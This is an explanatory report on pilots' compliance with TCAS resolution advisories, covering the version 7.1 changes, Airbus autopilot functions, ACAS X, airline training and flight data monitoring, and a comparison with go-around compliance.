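Version 7.1 replaced the command with "Level off, level off", which always requires a vertical speed of zero. The pilot must level off promptly at whatever height the aircraft has reached, without waiting to reach the next standard flight level. Pilots already know how to do this because they level off on every flight.

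The change could cause problems near busy airports, where an aircraft that levels off early might get in the way of a third one. Espindle and colleagues examined 518 encounters around Boston that had involved the old command. The change would have altered the required manoeuvre in only a quarter of them, because in most of the others the old command already required a vertical speed of zero. When the researchers simulated encounters with both versions, the new command increased the distance from the original traffic and caused no extra RAs with third aircraft. They could recreate only about a quarter of the recorded sequences, so this was a fairly small test.

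The new wording probably helps, since almost no crews in the later European radar study clearly climbed or descended faster after a level-off RA. There seems to be no comparable earlier count, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the wording. Many crews still levelled off too slowly, which clearer wording does less to fix.

### Reversing the command when one crew disobeys

Version 7.0 could reverse an RA when the aircraft were not separating as planned, but it did not do so in what engineers call a vertical chase, where both aircraft climbed or descended together and stayed within 100 ft of each other's height. A chase could develop when one crew followed its RA and the other followed a controller or relied on what it could see. European modelling had exposed the weakness in early 2000, before the near-collision over Japan and the Überlingen collision. Espindle and colleagues write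 that a reversal might have prompted action to avoid both accidents.

Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is responding correctly. If one is not, the system reverses the command to the crew that is obeying, for example from "Descend" to "Climb, climb NOW". It also changes the other crew's command to match what that crew is already doing, perhaps to "Maintain vertical speed, maintain".

This kind of reversal has two time limits. At least 10 seconds must have passed since the first RA, so that the crew has had a fair chance to follow it. At least 4 seconds must also remain before the closest point of approach, because a later command would achieve almost nothing. After the 2.5 seconds that the standard pilot model allows for reacting to a reversal, only 1.5 seconds would remain for the manoeuvre, at about 11.3 ft per second squared:

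½ × 11.3 ft/s² × (1.5 s)² ≈ 13 ft

The aircraft would pass the other one only 13 ft higher than if it had kept descending.

Over Überlingen, the RAs came 36 seconds before the collision. The time limits would have allowed a reversal from 26 seconds until 4 seconds before impact, which was long enough to help. Between 1,000 and 2,350 ft above the ground, an RA nominally comes 15 seconds before the closest point of approach, so the same two limits leave a window of one second.

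Espindle and colleagues tested the whole upgrade in 500,000 simulated encounters based on nine months of American radar data. The table gives the risk ratios, which here are calculated from near-collisions.

| Encounter | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| Both have TCAS but one crew does not respond | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.45% | 12.29% |

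The upgrade removed only 1% to 2.5% of the remaining risk. It was still worth having, since it increased the vertical miss distance in 91% of the cases where it changed it. The simulation also can't show the benefit to real pilots who misunderstood "Adjust", because its crews either respond or don't. But the first two rows differ far more than the columns do, since the remaining risk is six times as high when one of the two crews does not respond.

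In this simulation, the remaining risk was lower with an unresponsive TCAS aircraft than with an unequipped one, although ICAO warns that ignoring an RA is worse for the other aircraft than having no TCAS. The comparison may not be exact, but it suggests that ICAO's warning applies to particular geometries, such as the vertical chase, and not to the average encounter.

All these ratios are well below the European estimate of about a fifth. One reason is that 60% to 75% of the aircraft in the American encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in Europe, and TCAS II handles level aircraft better.

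### Slowing down before an advisory is needed

Botargues points out in *The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)* that crews often receive a level-off RA when they have done nothing wrong, because TCAS II does not take the cleared level into account. Suppose an aircraft is 400 ft below its cleared level and climbing at 2,500 ft per minute, while another cruises 1,000 ft above that level. The climbing aircraft would reach the other's height in 34 seconds, just inside the 35-second threshold for an RA at cruising altitudes. At 1,000 ft per minute, it would take 84 seconds and no RA would follow.

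Regulators ask pilots to reduce vertical speed by hand as they near their selected level. Airbus's TCAS Alert Prevention function (TCAP) does this automatically when a traffic advisory (TA) is issued. The flight guidance computer begins levelling off earlier and at a lower vertical speed, or reduces the vertical speed further if levelling off has already begun. Pilots must not manoeuvre on a TA alone, but TCAP is consistent with the reason for that ban because the aircraft still goes to the level that ATC has cleared. An Airbus test pilot told a 2010 seminar that the function required no change to TCAS or pilot training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

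The function works only when the autopilot or flight director is on. The flight director uses bars on the main display to show the pilot how to pitch and bank. Airbus' September 2021 article *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* lists the function as standard on the A350, A380s delivered since July 2013, A330s built since October 2017 and A320-family aircraft built since early 2021. Airlines can add it to many older aircraft.

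There seems to be no published count of the RAs that TCAP has prevented in service. It could prevent many, since level-off commands make up nearly two thirds of first RAs in Europe. But the compliance rate would be a misleading measure of its success for an airline or regulator. Crews follow level-off RAs much more often than climb or descend RAs, so preventing level-off RAs would lower the overall rate. If TCAP had prevented half of the level-off RAs in the European recordings and crews had responded to all the other RAs as they did, measured compliance would have fallen from about 55% to 50%.

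### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Even if unnecessary RAs are prevented, pilots can still fail to respond to necessary ones. *NextGen Collision Avoidance Human Factors Research Program* (Olson, 2013) describes an MD-88 airliner that ATC had levelled off 500 ft below a light aircraft. The plan was legal and sensible until the light aircraft manoeuvred towards the airliner. The airliner's crew did not respond to the RA, and the two aircraft passed 400 ft apart horizontally and 6 ft apart vertically.

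Airbus developed its other function after the Überlingen collision, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). Known as AP/FD TCAS, it connects TCAS to the autopilot and flight director:

1. At a TA, the TCAS mode arms and its name appears in blue on the display. The pilot flying calls "TCAS blue" and makes sure that the automatic thrust control is on.
2. At an RA, the mode engages. The autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 ft per minute inside the green band, or for zero if the command is "Level off".
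3. If TCAS II changes its command, the autopilot follows the new one.
4. When the conflict is over, the aircraft heads back towards its originally selected altitude at 1,000 ft per minute. The pilot then chooses a suitable mode for whatever ATC wants next.

The autopilot starts the manoeuvre without delay but builds it up gently, so the result is about the same as when a pilot responds within three to five seconds. Airbus also expects this to prevent excessive responses.

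The crew keeps full authority and can leave the autopilot on and watch it, fly by hand using the flight director bars, or disconnect both and use the ordinary procedure at any time. Pilots have to know how to respond with and without the function, because it may be out of order or missing from the next aircraft they fly.

All A350s and A380s have AP/FD TCAS, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In 2021 it was active on only slightly more than 30% of the A320-family and A330 aircraft in service. Some of the others already had all the necessary equipment, and their airlines only needed to activate the function. Manufacturers other than Airbus could also adopt it. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* notes that the European standards body EUROCAE has published a specification for it. SESAR has studied its use on every type of aircraft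 that carries TCAS.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories (RAs). If those aircraft received RAs at the usual long-haul rate of one per 1,050 flights, that figure is based on only about 120 events. It shows that pilots accept the automatic response, which had been far from certain, but it doesn't measure how much farther apart the aircraft passed.

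### What worked in the simulator

Amy Pritchett and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared automatic responses with two other remedies, better displays and better training. Pritchett and Fleming describe experiments in which airline pilots flew a simulator with a full version of TCAS while a controller guided them through a busy stream of arrivals into Dallas-Fort Worth. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement in resolving conflicts, so the experiments tested what pilots chose to do more than whether they could carry out an order.

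Pritchett and Fleming found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but that on average they complied for 96.6% of an RA's duration. If both figures cover the same runs, pilots in the remaining 32% failed to comply for about 11% of the RA on average, or less than three seconds of a 25-second RA.

Compliance depended heavily on the traffic situation and on whether the controller had pointed out the other aircraft. According to Olson, pilots who quickly reached the first commanded vertical speed also tended to comply better overall.

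The standard traffic display shows how near other aircraft are, while TCAS II bases its alerts mainly on the time left before they meet. This can make a correct RA look absurd. One pilot wrote, "Descending into an airplane that is clearly descending?" in a report quoted in *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display* (Cleveland, 2013). Cleveland designed displays that drew the alert boundaries, added a side view of the traffic and marked the safe altitude. The ones tested changed where pilots looked but had no significant effect on compliance.

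*Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS* (Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues, 2013) reports that a 45-minute training session, built around mistakes the researchers had observed, significantly improved compliance and reduced overly aggressive responses. The team put pilots in situations where TCAS and the controller disagreed, and *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* reports higher compliance in those situations. The crew near Bern who abandoned their climb might have benefited from such practice.

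When the autopilot flew the RA, full compliance rose overall. But the share of time in compliance fell sharply in crossing climbs, where TCAS commands the aircraft to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots left the autopilot on in 83% of runs. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports that those who disconnected it had generally received confusing guidance from the RA and contrary instructions from ATC. Crossing climbs are confusing in this way, which probably explains why compliance fell.

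Automation thus left much of the original problem in place. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) concludes that pilots disengaged the autopilot in some of the same situations where they had failed to comply by hand. A pilot who thinks an RA is wrong can refuse it as easily by pressing a button as by holding the controls still. Automation helps more when the pilot agrees with the command but responds too late or too weakly, which are the most common failures in radar data.

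The automatic response also in effect erased the pilots' earlier settings, so after the conflict they had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using and which speed or altitude ATC had assigned. Returning at the wrong speed or to the wrong level could start another conflict, so pilots need to practice responding to "Clear of conflict" as much as to the RA.

### Advisories that allow for a slow pilot

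ACAS X is designed to require less of the pilot. It weighs many possible futures by their probability, whereas TCAS II projects only one. Katz and colleagues explain how its designers computed the results in advance and stored them in a table that the aircraft consults in flight.

For vertical advisories, each entry in the table describes a situation with five values: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the last advisory given, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The table lists an expected penalty for every possible advisory, including none. The designers assigned a very large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA, to discourage unnecessary alerts.

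The computer fills the table backwards. It starts at the moment when the aircraft meet, where it knows which situations are near-collisions, and then steps back in time. At each step it calculates:

expected cost of an advisory = its own cost + the sum, over all possible next situations, of (probability × lowest expected cost from there)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 100 to issuing an RA. If waiting leaves a 2% chance of collision, the expected penalty for waiting is 200. If a "Climb" RA would cut that chance to 0.3%, its expected penalty is 130 (100 for the RA plus 30 for the remaining risk), so the system issues the RA. If the chance of collision were 1% with waiting and 0.1% with climbing, the expected penalties would be 100 and 110, and the system would wait.

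ACAS X models the pilot's response delay with a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet reacted has the same chance of reacting in each new second. If that chance were 20%, the average delay would be five seconds, as in TCAS II. But 33% of pilots would still not have reacted after five seconds (0.8⁵), and 11% would not have reacted after ten. An advisory that works only if the pilot reacts promptly therefore scores worse than one that leaves some margin.

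In flight, the system's measurements contain errors, so it looks up several possible situations in its table. For each advisory, it averages the penalties across those situations, weighted by how likely each one is, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. It repeats this about once a second. If the pilot has not responded, the aircraft's unchanged vertical speed leads to a different part of the table, where a stronger or reversed command may now have the lowest average penalty. The model doesn't distinguish a pilot who refuses an RA from one who responds very slowly. The system can adapt its advisories to either pilot, but it can't persuade one who refuses to comply.

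With this approach, ACAS X may alert a little later than a pilot might expect when two level aircraft are at almost the same height, because it waits until it is clearer which will end up above the other. Crews hear the same set of commands as before, and ACAS X coordinates with TCAS II, which many aircraft will carry for years.

Engineers can't check this kind of table by reading through rules, so they tested it heavily. They flew 279 scripted encounters, then flew the system across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the TAs and the tracking. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched simulations of ACAS X prototypes for the most likely sequences of events that ended in a near-collision. They also looked for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and passed the results to the designers.

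In 2017 EUROCONTROL expected that ACAS Xa might be available by 2020. By 2025 the system had international standards and an FAA technical standard for manufacturers. In 2026 American airlines still did not have to install it, although the NTSB had recommended requiring it.

### A system that does not wait for the pilot

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control automatically to prevent a crash. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and there is almost no time left to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then hands control back. The pilot can override it at any point. The Air Force has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. One was a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in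 2016 and could not have followed a rule or command, however clear.

Auto GCAS can act so late because a fighter can pull up violently and the ground does not move. By the time it intervenes, a pilot who meant to recover would normally have done so, and so has little reason to resent the interruption. An airliner responding to "Climb" needs about 30 seconds, including the pilot's reaction time, to gain 600 ft at the standard rate. Its collision-avoidance system therefore has to act while its crew may still believe nothing is wrong and the other crew may still change their aircraft's path.

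Airbus's function moves the aircraft only if the autopilot is on when the RA comes. If it is off, the flight director just shows the pilot what to do. Auto GCAS, by contrast, would act even if the pilot were flying by hand. In EUROCONTROL's survey, pilots had been flying by hand in about 40% of the cases where they did not follow an RA, compared with 30% of the cases where they did.

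## How airlines and regulators train, monitor and correct crews

At European rates, an airline pilot gets a resolution advisory (RA) about once in eight years, so few pilots can learn from experience how to respond. Airlines have to teach the response beforehand, use reports and recorded data to check how crews responded to real RAs, and then correct the pilots or the training. Published guidance covers each step in detail, but there is little evidence of how much any of these steps improves compliance.

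### Practising a rare event

When authorities in the United States, Japan and Europe first evaluated TCAS in service, they traced several problems to poor pilot training. These findings led to training objectives, which ICAO circulated in 1997 and again after the Überlingen collision. ICAO listed what pilots should know and be able to do, but did not prescribe a course. It advised that the essential items become compulsory for every operator.

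Training starts with theory, usually in a classroom, followed by a written or computer test. Pilots must show they understand how TCAS II issues alerts and what its limits are. They also learn to test the equipment, choose a display range and apply their airline's policy on TA-only mode.

Crews then practise in a simulator with a TCAS display and controls like those of their aircraft. ICAO's scenarios include ordinary climb and descend commands, RAs that only forbid certain vertical speeds, crossing RAs, reversals, and encounters with several aircraft. Crews should also see what happens when a pilot ignores an RA, responds late or goes the wrong way. To pass, they have to respond about as quickly and firmly as TCAS's designers assumed, as judged by an instructor, inspector or examiner. Refresher training may spread the full range of scenarios over two years.

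An airline without a suitable simulator may use an interactive computer program, as long as it requires responses in real time and shows pilots the right answer after a mistake. Such a program can teach a pilot to recognise a command, but it is less likely to teach how far to move the nose of a real aircraft. Weak responses are the most common failure in the radar data.

In its 2008 notice, the FAA asked airlines to repeat the message "fly the RA" in initial training, supervised airline flying, refresher courses and checks on normal flights. It considered the message particularly effective in a simulator exercise where a controller's instruction contradicts the RA. The FAA also wrote that American pilots seemed to understand the importance of responding promptly, yet radar data from around Boston had recently shown that only 13% of pilots flew climb RAs as required. Pilots may know the rule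 and still fly the manoeuvre badly.

Pilots in EUROCONTROL's 2017 survey were tested often enough. Of those who described an RA they had followed, 90% were tested on their response once a year. But the training did not cover all commands equally:

| Command | Pilots who had practised it |
|---|---|
| Climb | 2,333 |
| Adjust vertical speed | 2,309 |
| Descend | 2,254 |
| Increase climb | 1,843 |
| Increase descent | 1,769 |
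| Level off | 1,579 |
| Crossing climb | 930 |
| Crossing descend | 835 |

EUROCONTROL reports that about 30% of surveyed pilots had practised crossing RAs, and that no command had been practised by more than about 80%. It also notes that nobody reported practising a reversal. However, the published list of commands does not include reversals, so the questionnaire may not have offered that answer.

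In one of EUROCONTROL's cases, a Boeing 777 crew received an unfamiliar RA that contradicted the controller's instruction. The crew had overlooked a 4,000 ft limit on their departure chart and were climbing through 5,600 ft when they received a traffic advisory and the controller urgently told them to descend to 5,000 ft. They had started down when TCAS commanded "Climb, crossing climb" because another aircraft was descending through 6,000 ft, also to 5,000 ft. The crew kept descending, and the two aircraft came within 200 ft vertically and 0.61 nautical miles horizontally. The pilot flying had never received a crossing climb RA in flight, and the other two pilots had never received any RA.

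IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), the fullest guidance on following up RAs, describes a similar gap in Canada. In October 2016 two Dash 8 turboprops, one arriving at Sudbury and one leaving, came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. Both crews had received RAs. One captain was told to maintain vertical speed but manoeuvred against the command. The simulator syllabus had covered only climb and descend commands and their reversals, so the captain probably had little or no practice with this one. The airline's standard operating procedures also permitted the contrary manoeuvre.

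Real RAs come without notice, but many simulator exercises do not. Of the 497 pilots in the survey who said instructors warned them before a TCAS exercise, 76 (15%) described an RA they had not followed. Of the 544 who got no warning, 54 (10%) did. The difference is probably not due to chance, and EUROCONTROL suggests that pilots trained without warning react better in real encounters. But airlines that surprise their pilots may also train them better in other ways, so the survey can't show that surprise caused the difference. IATA and EUROCONTROL nevertheless recommend introducing the exercises without warning where possible. This takes little effort and tests whether pilots can respond when they are busy with something else.

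### Finding out how a crew responded

An airline can learn about an RA from several sources, and none is complete:

| Source | What it adds | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's safety report | What the pilots saw, heard and intended | Mistakes they did not notice or do not admit |
| Controller's report and radar recording | The paths of both aircraft and the instructions from air traffic control (ATC) | RAs that the crew did not mention on the radio |
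| RA message from the transponder to the ground | That an RA occurred, and usually its type | The exact time and some details of the command |
| Flight data monitoring (FDM) | The time of the RA, the vertical speed and the use of the autopilot | The crew's reasons and most of what the other aircraft did |

In flight data monitoring (FDM), airlines routinely use software to search recorded flight data for departures from procedure, including those that nobody reported. IATA and EUROCONTROL advise airlines to examine every resolution advisory (RA), because there are so few, and to work with the air traffic service involved, which can see both aircraft.

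Crews and operators also have legal duties to report RAs. Under the European Union's occurrence-reporting law, Regulation 376/2014, and its implementing rules, pilots must report an RA, normally within 72 hours. The American rule is narrower. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of an RA if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan and following the RA was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision. This test excludes many RAs and requires operators to judge how dangerous the encounter was.

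Other evidence can also be lost when crews fail to report. At Sudbury, neither crew told ATC how they had responded to their RAs, so the controllers did not realise how serious the encounter was and did not contact the investigators immediately. By the time anyone tried to secure the cockpit voice recorders, new sound had overwritten the recordings.

### Turning a recording into a score

IATA and EUROCONTROL give airlines a choice of two scoring methods, the same ones that EUROCONTROL used in its radar study. These are some of Method A's fixed limits for a first or later RA, in feet per minute:

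| Command | Followed | Not followed | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Climbing at 1,201–2,200 | Level, or climbing at up to 1,200 | Descending | Climbing faster than 2,200 |
| Increase climb | Climbing at 2,201–3,200 | Climbing at 1,000–2,200 | Climbing at less than 1,000, or descending | Climbing faster than 3,200 |
| Level off, from a climb | Between a climb of 300 and a descent of 500 | Climbing at 301–500 | Climbing faster than 500 | Descending faster than 500 |
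| Monitor vertical speed, with all climbs forbidden | Climbing at no more than 300, or descending | Not used | Climbing faster than 300 | Not used |

The limits for classifying responses to a level-off resolution advisory (RA) are close together. A crew still climbing at 300 ft per minute is classed as following the RA, but at 501 ft per minute its response is classed as "opposite". In the radar study, most crews labelled "opposite" were only slow to level off, so an airline that used the label to choose pilots for retraining could send many back to the simulator for the wrong fault.

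IATA now recommends that airlines use Method B for their own monitoring, and its guidance includes a spreadsheet for the calculations. The method puts weak responses in a separate category, which helps instructors because a pilot who responds weakly needs practice in flying the manoeuvre, while one who goes the wrong way may have misunderstood the command.

Neither score detects every problem. Some pilots start in the wrong direction and correct themselves within seconds, so they may pass a check made later in the manoeuvre. IATA and EUROCONTROL ask airlines to look for these cases separately, along with pulls on the controls hard enough to injure people and manoeuvres made on a traffic advisory alone. If the autopilot can fly the RA, the analyst should also check whether the crew disconnected it and, if so, the airline should find out why.

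The number of resolution advisories (RAs) can also help identify their causes. If an airline sees more "Level off" commands per flight, its crews may be approaching their cleared levels too fast. The airline can then address the cause by changing its climb and descent procedure, rather than trying to correct how pilots respond to RAs. A cluster of RAs at one airport may be due to a badly designed route or closely spaced runways.

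### Talking to the crew

If the crew filed a report, an analyst attaches the flight data to it and a safety manager decides whether to close the case or speak to the pilots. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that the manager go through an animation of the flight with both pilots, with a training captain present if possible. The meeting is supposed to be a chance to learn. If it reveals a gap in a pilot's skills, the airline can add a training session, in a simulator if necessary.

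If the crew doesn't file a report, the safety manager usually doesn't know who was flying. Depending on the airline's policy, only the flight data monitoring (FDM) gatekeeper, a trusted person who can link a recording to the crew's names, may contact the crew. The gatekeeper first asks them to file a report. If they don't and their names stay protected, the gatekeeper conducts the debriefing.

Under this arrangement, a manager who sees a dangerous response in the data may be unable to order the pilot into a simulator the next day. But FDM records every flight, and pilots are unlikely to accept that unless they trust the airline not to use the data to discipline them. The compromise seems reasonable for RAs, since the gatekeeper can still explain the mistake to the crew and the training department can use the case without their names.

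Individual feedback reaches only the few pilots who have had an RA, so an airline has to change its syllabus to reach the rest. ICAO made discussing problems the airline has found an essential part of refresher training, and IATA and EUROCONTROL want both classroom and simulator sessions to use the results of monitoring. An airline that finds many weak climbs, for example, could have pilots practise holding 1,500 ft per minute until the command changes. If it finds RAs issued without a credible threat, it should report them to the manufacturer or regulator. Fixing the faults behind them would give pilots less reason to distrust later RAs.

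### Just culture and its limits

Just culture is a policy of punishing gross negligence and wilful violations but not honest mistakes. Airlines need it because much of what they know about a resolution advisory (RA) comes from the pilots who may have responded to it incorrectly.

Under EU Regulation 376/2014, employers may not penalise staff because of what an occurrence report contains, and states may not bring proceedings over unintended breaches that they learn about only from a report. National criminal law still applies. The protection against employer penalties does not cover wilful misconduct, or severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. A separate EU rule requires airlines to run flight data monitoring (FDM) on aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kg, keep the programme non-punitive and protect the sources of the data.

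US airlines run flight data monitoring voluntarily, under the name Flight Operational Quality Assurance. The FAA may not use data from a programme it has approved to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the pilots' union reviews employees' reports. The FAA generally does not punish a pilot whose report the committee accepts, but the programme excludes intentional disregard for safety.

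These rules clearly protect a pilot who tried to follow an RA but climbed too gently. A pilot who saw the other aircraft and chose to ignore the RA is harder to classify, because the choice was deliberate even if the pilot sincerely thought it safe. In Europe, that pilot has broken the rule, but whether the refusal amounts to wilful misconduct depends on the facts. In the United States, the FAA's guidance may have allowed it. Retraining seems the better response to a first such refusal, since the airline wants to correct a mistaken belief about how well pilots can judge an encounter by eye. A pilot who refuses again after a debriefing has a much weaker claim to an honest mistake.

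Since the early 1990s, the FAA has warned in its guidance that "fear of later FAA scrutiny" may delay a pilot's response to an RA and so reduce or remove the protection. Pilots may fear being punished for obeying an RA because doing so usually means leaving an ATC clearance. The FAA removed the legal basis for this fear in 1995, when it wrote the exception for RAs into its regulations, but a pilot who expects an interrogation after any deviation may still hesitate. An airline should therefore make it clear that following an RA will never get a pilot into trouble, even if the RA later proves unnecessary.

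### How regulators check airlines

ICAO's 2002 letter asked states to check the procedures in each airline's manuals, its initial and refresher training, and whether its crews show in their regular proficiency checks that they can respond to an RA. In the EU, national authorities audit each airline over a cycle that normally lasts two years, though they can extend it for airlines with a good record.

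An inspector could have found both airline faults at Sudbury by reading documents, because the standard operating procedures permitted a manoeuvre against the resolution advisory (RA) and the training syllabus left out a type of command. But the regulator needs to discuss flight data monitoring results with an airline, not just read its documents, to learn that half of its crews respond too weakly to RAs.

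ICAO's *Annual EUR Regional Aviation Safety Plan 2023-2025 Implementation Report* (2025) covers 56 states in and around Europe. By the end of 2024, 24 had completed an action on keeping up a regular dialogue with airlines about flight data monitoring (FDM), and 27 had promoted the correct response to resolution advisories (RAs) through guidance or a campaign. These figures count what authorities did, so a state can complete both actions without its pilots responding to RAs any better. The reason states most often gave for being behind was a shortage of experienced staff. ICAO also says airlines can be reluctant to share flight data because they might be identified.

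EUROCONTROL can draw attention to a safety problem, but it cannot discipline an airline. In 2015 it reviewed serious incidents with 14 air traffic service providers to choose five safety priorities for the European network. One was crews not following resolution advisories (RAs), chosen mainly because this had happened in two of the seven most severe losses of separation in cruising airspace. Others included aircraft flying without a working transponder and controllers failing to notice the nearest conflicting aircraft.

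Two cases are too few to show how common the problem was, but they justified an investigation. The pilot survey followed. EUROCONTROL recommended that airlines, pilots' associations and regulators use flight data monitoring more. It also asked air traffic service providers to track resolution advisories that pilots didn't follow and report changes in their frequency and severity.

### Does any of this raise compliance?

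The EUROCONTROL experts who expected little from training and enforcement found only two other preventive barriers, meaning measures that could stop a crew from failing to follow an RA. A barrier scored three points for each kind of failure it would prevent effectively and one for each it would prevent partly, so the maximum was 66:

| Barrier | Score out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Training crews to follow RAs and enforcing the SOPs | 12 |
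| An autopilot function that slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory | 9 |
| Better training that includes crossing RAs, reversals and several aircraft at once | 4 |

All three barriers received the lowest rating because each worked against only a few kinds of failure. The experts judged each barrier alone, so the analysis is less informative about a programme that combines them, for example by using flight data monitoring to find weak responses and simulator sessions to correct them.

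The experimental evidence is more encouraging. The 45-minute course at Georgia Tech improved compliance in a simulator, though the result does not show how long the effect lasts or whether it carries over to airline flying. EUROCONTROL's survey offers weak support for the same conclusion. Among pilots who described an RA they had not followed, 84% were tested once a year, compared with 90% of those who described one they had followed. Other differences between the two groups could easily explain that gap.

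There seems to be no published comparison of how crews flew RAs before and after an airline changed its training or a regulator ran a campaign. One reason is that a single airline gets too few RAs to measure the effect reliably. An airline that makes 300,000 flights a year and gets one RA per 3,000 flights would have 100 a year. If its crews followed 55 in the year before a new course and 65 in the year after, the difference could be due to chance, because a gap that large would appear in about one comparison in six even if crews' behavior had not changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of ten percentage points, the airline would need about 375 RAs in each period, or almost four years of data before the course and almost four years after it.

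Pooling airlines' data would shorten the wait. IATA's Flight Data eXchange (FDX), a database to which airlines contribute flight data anonymously, recorded 2,434 RAs between January 2017 and October 2021, about 500 a year. If analysts scored them all by one method, they could detect a change of that size across the participating airlines with about a year of data from before the change and a year from after it. They would have to compare each type of RA separately, since preventing level-off RAs lowers the overall rate.

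IATA has published the number and altitude of the RAs in FDX, but not how well crews followed them. It planned to add Method B indicators to the FDX dashboard in 2025 so that airlines could use the results in training. Its web page on mid-air collisions still describes this as a plan. The 2025 edition of IATA's *Annual Safety Report* has a section on improving the measurement of RAs, but there is no clear public confirmation that the indicators are in use.

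CANSO (2025), the trade body for air traffic service providers, also publishes monthly worldwide counts of resolution advisories (RAs) to its members, which showed a fall in December 2025. A lower count may mean that fewer aircraft are getting too close, or that fewer are flying. The count does not show whether crews followed the RAs they received.

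## What other mandatory procedures show about compliance

Airlines usually require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Pilots do so in about 3% of unstable approaches. In Ontario, Canada, hospitals reported using a compulsory surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations, but deaths did not clearly fall. Comparing these rules with the one on resolution advisories (RAs) gives some idea of why people follow some procedures and not others, but the rules differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

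### Landings that the rules forbid

Pilots abandon a landing by going around, which means they add power, climb away and usually make another approach. Most airlines require this if the aircraft is below a set height, often 1,000 ft above the ground, and breaches any of several limits. The limits cover its path, speed, rate of descent, engine power, and the position of its wheels and flaps.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) investigated for the Flight Safety Foundation why crews land from unstable approaches when the rules require them to go around. The 3% compliance figure comes from earlier industry data, not from the study's own research. In those data, 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable, and crews continued 95% to 97% of them to landing, which means they complied in only 3% to 5% of cases. Airlines that tracked their own compliance mostly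 gave similar figures off the record. A couple reported nearly 100%, so low compliance may not be inevitable.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but their calculation is doubtful. They take a finding that a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and multiply that figure by 65%, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing. But excursions are only 33% of accidents, so preventing 83% of them would remove about 27% of the total. Elsewhere they cite an analysis in which going around could have prevented more than 80% of all approach and landing accidents, which would support the 54% estimate.

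### Why crews keep going

The Presage Group, a consultancy where Curtis works, surveyed 2,340 pilots anonymously online and asked each to describe their latest unstable approach. If a pilot had both landed from an unstable approach and abandoned one in the previous five years, the researchers chose at random which one the pilot would describe. This helps separate the circumstances from the pilot's general attitude to risk. But the two groups were very unequal, at 36% and 16% of the sample, and the pilots already knew how each approach had ended.

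Pilots who went around rated the risk of the approach at 4.20 on average on a six-point scale, while those who landed rated it at 2.36. The pilots who went around had also more often met wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway. Blajev and Curtis stress that pilots who continued thought their company's criteria unrealistic. Yet the two groups agreed with company policy to almost the same extent, at 4.29 for those who went around and 4.24 for those who landed.

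This resembles the survey of RAs, in which pilots most often explained a refusal by saying that they could see the other aircraft. In both cases, many pilots seem to have accepted the rule in general but judged that they did not need to follow it that time. The pilots who landed mostly described the landing as normal, but many still regretted it. They agreed moderately that they should not have made that decision, scoring 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 for pilots who went around.

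Fear of punishment did not distinguish the groups. Similar shares of pilots who went around (50%) and pilots who landed (45%) said that their company reprimanded pilots for landing from unstable approaches. Prompting from the other pilot may have mattered more. Across the survey, 56% of pilots who went around recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed.

Presage also surveyed airline managers, and 128 gave usable answers. Most could not say how often their own crews complied. Those who gave an estimate put the rate at 34% on average, and those who quoted their company's flight data put it at 44%. Blajev and Curtis consider these figures implausible given an industry rate of 3%. Some may have been accurate, since managers interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, but the sample is too small and self-selected to tell.

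Many airlines' monitoring software reports an approach only if the aircraft breaches more than one limit, although their policy requires a go-around after one breach. Of the managers surveyed, 37% disagreed that they debriefed every crew that broke the policy. A pilot could reasonably conclude that the airline tolerates a single breach.

### Changing the rule as well as enforcing it

Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set targets for compliance and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. They also want to change the rule against such landings. The pilots surveyed thought that an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 ft, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 ft. Pilots may stop taking a rule seriously, even in dangerous cases, if it forbids many landings they consider harmless.

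One proposal would let crews adjust some limits within boundaries set by the airline. For example, a policy might require the aircraft to touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could extend this to ten seconds if both pilots agreed before the descent. The foundation drafted new guidelines but decided to try them in service before adopting them. NASA research such as *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* has also explored possible new limits.

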